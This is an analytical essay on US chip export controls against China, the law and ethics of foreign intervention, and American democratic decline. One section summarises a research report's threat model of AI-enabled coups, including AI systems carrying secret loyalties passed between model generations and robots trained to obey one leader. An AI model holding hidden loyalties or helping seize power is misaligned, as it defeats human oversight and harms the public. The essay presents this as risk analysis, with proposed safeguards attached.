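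Better algorithms also shorten the lead that chips can buy. Suppose the United States has eleven times China's compute, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. If China gets the same algorithms, it can match a present American model after

t = ln 11 / ln r years

Researchers disagree widely about r. Older work put it at about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, although a reader on LessWrong objected that a few unusually wasteful models produced the high figure.

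| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if China's compute stays fixed | Delay if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 26 months | 16 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 6 months |

Only the lowest rate gives a lead as long as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

The table probably understates the value of chips, because China would not get every algorithm at once. Laboratories keep their best ideas secret, and many of them help most in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for one of Meta's models. Its developers did this with clever algorithms, but the most effective ones work best at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*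 (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this using invented numbers, with one technique making a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient.

Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

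If China had as much labour as the United States but one eleventh of the compute, it would make progress at about 34 per cent of the American rate. If AI did all the research, labour would also depend on chips, and the rate would fall to 9 per cent. A shortage of chips therefore hurts a country more as AI takes over research, which supports Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute compounds. But Tadepalli thinks AI explains less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, because the company probably gave its researchers more compute at the same time.

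Denying chips can therefore slow a rival's research and limit how many copies of a model it can run. It is much less likely to keep China from reaching any particular level of AI ability for long.

### What repression needs

Slowing China's AI does little for people living under the CCP if the police already have models good enough to suppress dissent on a large scale. Remler argues for judging Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American AI, because a better American model doesn't make the Chinese ones less effective. He adds that attention to rankings makes people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

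A rough calculation suggests that some surveillance would take few chips. If each of China's 1.4 billion people wrote 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of messages a day, the total would be 7 trillion tokens. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a small model with 10 billion parameters would need 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day. At the speed assumed above, about 4,000 H200s could do this. A model ten times as large would need about 40,000, which is also Grunewald's estimate of licensed sales.

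That covers one quick reading of text. Watching video from hundreds of millions of cameras would take far more compute, and so would running the AI that Amodei fears, which infers disloyalty from innocent conversations. Controls could limit the size of these systems or delay them. But the government decides who gets scarce chips, so a shortage is likely to affect hospitals and start-ups before the secret police.

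### Shrinking chances and Taiwan

Chip controls work by making China's relative position worse each year. In the model of shifting power, a government that expects a large and rapid decline has a reason to fight before it happens. The more effective the controls are, the more reason Beijing would have to expect such a decline.

Limits on China's access to chips could most easily lead to war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war would have cut off their own supply. The more thoroughly Washington excludes them, the less China loses if fighting or a blockade stops the factories. The American AI industry would still lose most of its new chips, so if Beijing could not catch up, it might be tempted to stop production to slow the United States.

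There are good reasons to doubt that chip controls greatly increase the risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A war would still wreck China's trade and cut off the ordinary chips that its factories buy from Taiwan. In early 2021, well before the broad controls of October 2022, American commanders were already warning of an attack by 2027, so Beijing's interest in the island does not depend on AI. Selling chips to China is also risky, because AI that speeds up military decisions could, as Remler notes, shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. Nothing so far shows that the controls have made an attack more likely, but any such effect would be greatest if they worked much better than they do now.

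Washington could reduce the temptation by moving more chip production out of Taiwan, and TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Over time, though, that would also give Americans one less reason to defend Taiwan.

### Chinese retaliation

China has responded to US chip controls by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In October 2025, it announced broad controls on rare earths, shortly after the United States extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

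The two governments then backed down together. Beijing suspended the new rare-earth controls, and Washington suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Limits on a rival's power may therefore fail because the government that imposed them trades them away.

China's commerce ministry proposed AI export controls in October 2026, including controls on technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would require companies to get permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

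It is unclear how far this is retaliation. The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, and the draft came a month before the American rule on remote access. The draft gives Beijing something to bargain with, and it could also let China withhold its next generation of models from countries that now rely on Chinese ones, much as Washington withholds chips.

### Racing and carelessness

Anthropic argues that a long American lead would let both countries be more careful. But a laboratory short of chips may test its models less for dangerous behaviour, because testing uses chips that could otherwise improve the models. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The chip shortage might have contributed to that, but so might weaker rules or a different view of a company's duties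 to its users.

Ding doubts that a bigger lead is safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and others, in which adding competitors makes a race more dangerous when capabilities are low but can make it less dangerous when they are high. Because the paper models simplified teams, it cannot establish whether a bigger lead would make a race between the United States and China safer. It does show that a bigger lead could either increase or reduce safety.

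Limiting one input to AI development can also push developers towards another. Kaplan warns that if laboratories agreed to cap only pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own. Chinese developers who cannot get chips have a similar incentive to distil American models, which may copy the models' abilities without their safeguards.

### A world of separate blocs

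In Anthropic's preferred scenario, Chinese AI companies have lost their global market "outside of a narrow group of autocracies". The paper treats this as a success, and it might be one for the democracies, but people in those autocracies could end up living under governments that share one supplier of surveillance technology and have little contact with any alternative.

The November rule might push more countries towards such a bloc. Malaysian and Brazilian companies now need American permission to buy chips that they could import freely until recently. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Some governments will comply, but others may decide that a slower Huawei system is worth having if Washington cannot take it away. Huawei would first have to make enough chips to export.

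Ding thinks a clean division is unrealistic because American and Chinese technology is so mixed. For example, Perplexity, an American start-up, has offered customers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But new controls from both governments are making such mixtures harder to maintain.

Two blocs might keep the peace for a long time. But theories of permanent rule assume that a government faces no competition, and a bloc that outsiders neither trade with nor threaten would face very little. Containment left the Soviet Union exposed to comparison with richer and freer neighbours. Advocates of restraint who want to put the same slow pressure on China would need to keep trade, travel and information flowing while denying it chips.

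### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a government dialogue on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier talks. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Tsinghua University and Brookings have also held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks since 2019.

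The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is still the firmest result in that account. The summit produced an agreement to talk but set no limit on what either country may build. It did not prevent China's draft controls in October or the American rule in November.

Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, wants the two governments to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle and to work out in detail what it requires. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and expects mistrust and verification problems to rule out much openness about weapons. His colleague Xiao Qian fears that a government could mistake a malfunction, or an attack by someone else, for a deliberate strike, so she proposes better channels for reporting serious AI incidents. Such channels would be useful even to governments that agree on nothing else.

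An agreement on "AI safety" could also hide a disagreement about what the term means. Remler points out that China's official framework for AI safety lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. American negotiators could end up endorsing research that helps control dangerous models and also helps censors.

Ding argues that stricter chip controls undermine cooperation, particularly if governments ever want to use the chips to verify an agreement. Anthropic believes that talks go best when America is well ahead. The record does not clearly support either view. The Geneva meeting, the nuclear statement and the summit all took place while the United States was restricting chips, so controls do not rule out talks. But China's models were only months behind at the time of the summit, so Beijing did not need to be far behind to agree to a dialogue. The deadline of 17 February, when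 Chinese companies could lose much of their rented compute, will be an early test of whether the dialogue can continue when controls seriously limit China's access to compute.

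## Who has the right to decide, and who can be trusted with the power

A country may choose whom it sells chips to, so export controls raise few questions about rights, but overthrowing a foreign government raises many, starting with Patel's question of who gets to decide. Even if someone has the right to do it, those strong enough to do it may not be fit to hold such power.

### What international law allows

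Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. Removing a government by force plainly breaks this rule. There are two exceptions. Article 51 lets a state defend itself, or help to defend another, "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

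Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Many accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but very few would let a state attack because a rival may become dangerous in a few years. A panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 concluded that a government with that fear should take its evidence to the Security Council.

The UN Security Council has wide discretion over when to authorise force, and in 1994 it used that discretion to support democracy by authorising the removal of the junta that had overthrown Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. But China and Russia can each veto such a decision. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so China could block a resolution against itself.

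The leading judgment on helping rebels is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined Nicaraguan harbours. Washington said it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours, because Nicaragua was supplying rebels there. The court rejected this defence by twelve votes to three. It held that giving weapons to rebels is unlawful but does not amount to an armed attack.

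The judges also held that no state may coerce another over matters that every state may decide for itself, including its political system. Arming and training the contras was a use of force. Funding them was not a use of force, but it was still unlawful intervention. Cutting off American aid and trade did not break the rule against intervention, though the trade embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

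By this reasoning, a state may lawfully refuse to sell chips but may not pay for a coup. Giving every citizen a protective AI falls between the two, because offering people information coerces nobody, but using the AI to organise a revolt might. In *Nicaragua v. US*, Appelbaum and Wippman (1986) took the judgment to mean that no state, however powerful, may lawfully use armed force to change another's political structure. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, so nobody could enforce the ruling.

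Some people appeal to the "responsibility to protect", which governments endorsed at a UN summit in 2005. Under it, other states should be ready to act together if a state is manifestly failing to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. But the Security Council must still authorize any use of force, and dictatorship is not one of the four grounds. The idea lost support after 2011, when Russia and China complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect Libyan civilians into regime change.

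None of the accepted grounds for intervention therefore covers a government that may one day be impossible to remove. It has not attacked anyone and is not about to. Becoming entrenched is not one of the four crimes, and there is usually no ousted elected president to ask for help, as Haiti's did. The Security Council could call entrenchment a threat to the peace, but a permanent member could veto that to protect itself or an ally.

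Interventionists can reply that a legal system in which dictators can veto their own removal deserves limited respect. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". But NATO was responding to killings and expulsions that had already begun, not to a forecast. The ban on force also protects democracies. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly with a false claim of genocide, and if forecasts became grounds for war, Beijing could produce a forecast about American AI to justify an attack.

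### Surveillance as a crime against humanity

Amodei wants a narrower change to the law. He argues that using powerful AI for large-scale surveillance or mass propaganda, and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, should in some cases count as crimes against humanity.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists the acts that qualify as crimes against humanity, including murder, torture, unlawful imprisonment and persecution. The acts must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. This definition already covers some of what Amodei fears. If police use AI to find thousands of dissidents and then lock them up, the imprisonment may be a crime against humanity. Reading everybody's messages without arresting anyone is much harder to fit under the present definition.

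Members of the court could add surveillance to the list, but the change would bind only those that accepted it, and China, Russia and the United States are not members. Governments also plan to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity at UN conferences in 2028 and 2029. Drafting a definition would be difficult because the intelligence agencies of several democracies also collect communications in bulk, and their governments would want it to exclude those agencies.

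If the proposal succeeded, courts could prosecute the officials responsible, and governments would have a stronger reason to punish companies that sold them the tools. These uses of AI would also come under the responsibility to protect, so the Security Council could authorise force to stop them, but no state would gain a right to attack on its own. A dictator who avoided the forbidden practices would not commit a crime merely by staying in office. The proposal therefore supports Amodei's taboo on certain uses of AI, but not the stronger view that autocracy itself is unacceptable.

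Xinjiang suggests that a legal label may achieve little. Police there used a data system to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation and detention. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of them may amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even holding a debate. The label could also backfire, since a ruler who expects a trial has one more reason to stay in office. It might work best on engineers and suppliers, who travel abroad and have careers to protect.

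### Must a people free itself?

The classic moral argument against liberating other countries comes from John Stuart Mill's essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill thought that the only reliable test of whether a people can keep its freedom is whether it will fight and suffer to win it. He also thought the struggle itself teaches the habits that a free country needs. He made an exception for peoples whose rulers depend on foreign help, as when Russian troops helped Austria to crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849. (Another exception, for peoples he considered barbarous, excused British rule in India.)

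If AI makes revolt hopeless, Mill's test no longer works, because a people's failure to revolt would not show that they care too little about freedom. His point about habits still holds, since a foreign army gives citizens no practice in governing themselves. Before the regime is entrenched, people can still free themselves, so Mill would tell outsiders to wait. Once it is entrenched, his objection is much weaker, but interventionists themselves say it is then too late to act. They could reasonably extend his argument to a people about to lose the power to revolt, though this again depends on a forecast.

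Mill's exception for foreign support may be more useful. A dictator whose police rely on imported AI depends partly on another country to stay in power. Mill's reasoning would support cutting off the supply, or giving the dictator's opponents comparable help, without an invasion.

Michael Walzer developed Mill's view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a community has a right to work out its own politics, even if the result is not free, and that foreigners usually know too little to decide that a government doesn't fit its people. He allowed outsiders to intervene to help a people already fighting for independence, to counter another state's intervention, or to stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. The philosopher David Luban objected in 1980 that a tyranny may fit its people only because it has forced them to conform.

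Walzer's presumption is more plausible while governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, whose cooperation is at least weak evidence that they accept their rulers. A government that could replace these people with machines would lack that evidence. An interventionist might add that permanent, total surveillance is a kind of enslavement. This can be argued once such surveillance exists, but it is harder to argue about a country whose people still joke about their leaders in private.

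In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argued that liberal countries should tolerate some undemocratic peoples and treat them as equals. These "decent" peoples respect basic human rights, do not attack others, and have some system for consulting their members and answering dissent. "Outlaw states" are aggressive or violate those basic rights. In his view, other countries may pressure them and, if the abuses are grave and sanctions fail, intervene by force.

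Rawls's position conflicts with the view that no autocracy is acceptable once powerful AI exists. A monarchy could still be what Rawls calls decent if it used AI to sort petitions and answer complaints, but not if it used AI to find and silence the people complaining. China's treatment of the Uyghurs makes its government hard to describe as decent. But Rawls's test for using force depends on how bad the abuses are, not on how long the government may last.

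### Acting on a forecast

In *Preventive War* (2004), Luban asked what would happen if every state were allowed to attack rivals whose growing strength threatened it. Two rivals could then both have permission to attack, and each would know it, so both would have reason to strike first. The United States and China are in roughly this position over AI. Luban allowed an exception for the likely victims of a state with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a threatening arms build-up. That might justify attacking an AI-armed aggressor, but not a government that only oppresses its own people.

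Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane were more willing to permit preventive force, provided someone could hold the attacker to account. Under their 2004 proposal, a state would present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking, and if the Council refused to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would check the evidence after the attack, and the state would face penalties if the evidence turned out to be false.

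This kind of accountability works better for claims about hidden weapons than for claims about entrenchment. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion and report that Saddam Hussein had no such weapons, but after a coup in Beijing, no inspector could establish that the old government would otherwise have ruled forever. A commission could check narrower claims, such as that a government had bought enough drones to replace its riot police. Interventionists who accept this accountability should therefore base their case on specific preparations, even though these may not become visible until late.

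Fernando Tesón and Bas van der Vossen debate the general question of intervention in *Debating Humanitarian Intervention* (2017). Tesón holds that a government deserves to be left alone only to the extent that it protects its citizens' rights, so a tyrant has no claim of his own against removal. He thinks outsiders may use force against severe tyranny if they can expect to do enough good to justify the harm.

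Van der Vossen argues against intervention because wars kill innocent people, so anyone who starts one needs good evidence beforehand that it will succeed, and past interventions have mostly gone too badly to provide that evidence. This argument does not depend on dictators having any rights.

The threat of permanent rule strengthens Tesón's case for intervention, because a successful intervention could also help future generations. It doesn't make success more likely, so van der Vossen's objection stands. Both would probably oppose intervening against a nuclear power, because Tesón's own test rules out a war that could kill more people than it frees. They would be more likely to disagree about a weak dictatorship that was importing the tools to entrench its rule.

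### What the people concerned want

Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression, and that they have no say in what their government does. They would also have no say in a foreign plan to remove that government, though they would suffer most of the resulting harm.

It is hard to find out what people living under authoritarian governments want. More than 90 per cent of Chinese people tell survey researchers that they support the CCP, but some of them are afraid to answer honestly. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a list experiment to get round this. One group sees a few harmless statements, and another sees the same list plus one about supporting the party. Participants say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any particular one. If the groups'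 averages were 1.8 and 2.4, the difference would imply that about 60 per cent support the party. In the actual experiments, estimated support was between 50 and 70 per cent. The researchers regard this as an upper limit, because some people may still have been cautious.

Ordinary polls greatly understate opposition to the government, but hundreds of millions of people may still support it. Its opponents do not necessarily want foreigners to remove it. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2004, about six in ten Iraqis said that getting rid of Saddam had been worth the hardship, but a majority wanted the foreign troops to leave at once. Exiles can speak more freely than people at home, but they are not a representative sample, and they would not be bombed if there were a war.

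Majority support for a war would not settle the matter, because the majority cannot consent on behalf of the neighbours who would die. Interventionists can answer that people born under a permanent dictatorship would not have consented to that either, and that honest surveys will become rarer as AI surveillance improves. These are fair points, but neither is evidence that people would accept a war now. They do give outsiders a reason to build safe ways to ask people what they want while they still can.

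### The same power at home

Foreign officials who could overthrow any government would also be dangerous to their own country. In a report for Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They were writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. Nobody has tested the argument, and it rests on three developments:

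1. **AI that obeys one leader replaces soldiers and officials.** In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
2. **AI systems have secret loyalties.** A chief executive could have one generation of AI hide a loyalty to him in the next, until it reached the armed forces.
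3. **A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves.** They could use it to plan, hack or design weapons without a large staff, any of whom might expose them. They might need to control only part of the military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

Replacing soldiers with robots trained to obey the president would remove a check on his power, because soldiers sometimes hold back. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some soldiers and commanders held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon gave way within about six hours.

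The hacking, planning, propaganda and drones that could bring down a foreign government could also bring down the government at home. Preparing to use them abroad would increase that danger, because the programme would have to be secret and answer to very few people. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups. An agency that wanted to overthrow the CCP would need a version without that rule, and that version would be just as capable of helping with a coup in Washington. Forethought adds that a coup in the country leading in AI might eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. Using these means to displace dictators could therefore lead to the permanent dictatorship they were meant to prevent.

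Davidson and his co-authors believe that safeguards could make the risk of a coup very low. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power, and give legislators the expertise to oversee it. Independent auditors could check the AI for secret loyalties. Some of these measures would slow a covert campaign abroad, so a government in a hurry would be tempted to skip them.

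### Democratic decline in the United States

The United States is the only democracy with a realistic chance of displacing the CCP, and its own checks on power have weakened. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to rate countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which requires limits on the executive as well as fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for 2025. In one year it fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. A decline of this size took about four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about ten in Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

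The score for the legislature's ability to restrain the US president fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century. The score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Election scores hardly changed, but V-Dem updates most of them only in election years, so the 2025 figures describe the 2024 election. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, though Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out that the country still counts as an electoral democracy.

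Other ratings also show a decline, though they differ on its size. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three measures, including V-Dem's, and found that all three fell notably in 2025. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 93 in 2005, and lists government accountability and media freedom as serious concerns. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that an intergovernmental institute gave American democracy its lowest rating in 50 years of measurement. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) reports that the US government invited no international observers to November's midterm elections.

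The most recent survey of experts is a little more hopeful. For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists in July to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating was 60, up from 53 in April 2025 but below 67 in November 2024. About 55 per cent thought the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41 per cent thought it had unfair elections and weak checks. All these ratings depend on judgement, and academics may judge a president they dislike too harshly. But so many separate groups would be unlikely to see a decline if nothing had happened.

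Intervening abroad may itself have lowered experts' ratings of American democracy. In Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), experts who answered before American forces seized Maduro, in a raid Congress had not approved, gave an average rating of 60, and those who answered afterwards gave 56. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups consisted of different people and experts considered many other recent events more serious threats to democracy. But it fits the worry that a president who can remove foreign leaders without Congress's approval will face fewer limits at home.

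The ratings also show how much would depend on who drew up the list of targets. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies, home to 74 per cent of the world's people. They include India, where voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2024. Few interventionists have India in mind. A coalition of democracies like the one Buchanan and Keohane proposed would have to settle such cases, and it might be doubtful whether some of its own members were democracies.

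### The reply that worse hands would hold the power

Amodei accepts much of this. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need but can turn on the body it protects, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He responds with his rule that democracies should not use AI in ways that would make them more like their adversaries.

The rule works well against mass surveillance at home, where Amodei thinks the present law has gaps. He believes the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could then work out most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. The rule gives less guidance about action abroad. A democracy that secretly chose another country's rulers and kept them in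 power with drones would look rather like its adversaries, but its officials could still call this defence.

Someone also has to enforce the rule. Amodei suggests more direct oversight of the most dangerous systems, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. In the United States that mostly means Congress, and V-Dem found the greatest weakening in Congress's restraint on the president.

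He tells people who would rather not arm democracies at all that he does not think there is any other way. If democracies give up powerful AI, the CCP will not, and the better government's restraint will not make people safer. Even a weakened American democracy has contested elections and courts that rule against the president, whereas V-Dem places China near the bottom of its scale. This is a convincing argument against unilateral disarmament.

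This argument justifies having enough power to resist an AI-armed dictatorship, but interventionists need it to justify overthrowing one, which requires more power and fewer people able to say no. Chinese leaders can use the same argument about Washington, and they could cite its attacks on Venezuela and Iran as evidence.

The argument also assumes that the more trustworthy government will stay that way. Any power to overthrow governments that the United States builds now will pass to a president who has not yet been chosen. Bright Line Watch asked its experts how American democracy would rate in 2032. Their average forecast was 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican he endorses wins. Most of these experts may well prefer Democrats, but any voter can have the same concern about the candidate they trust least.
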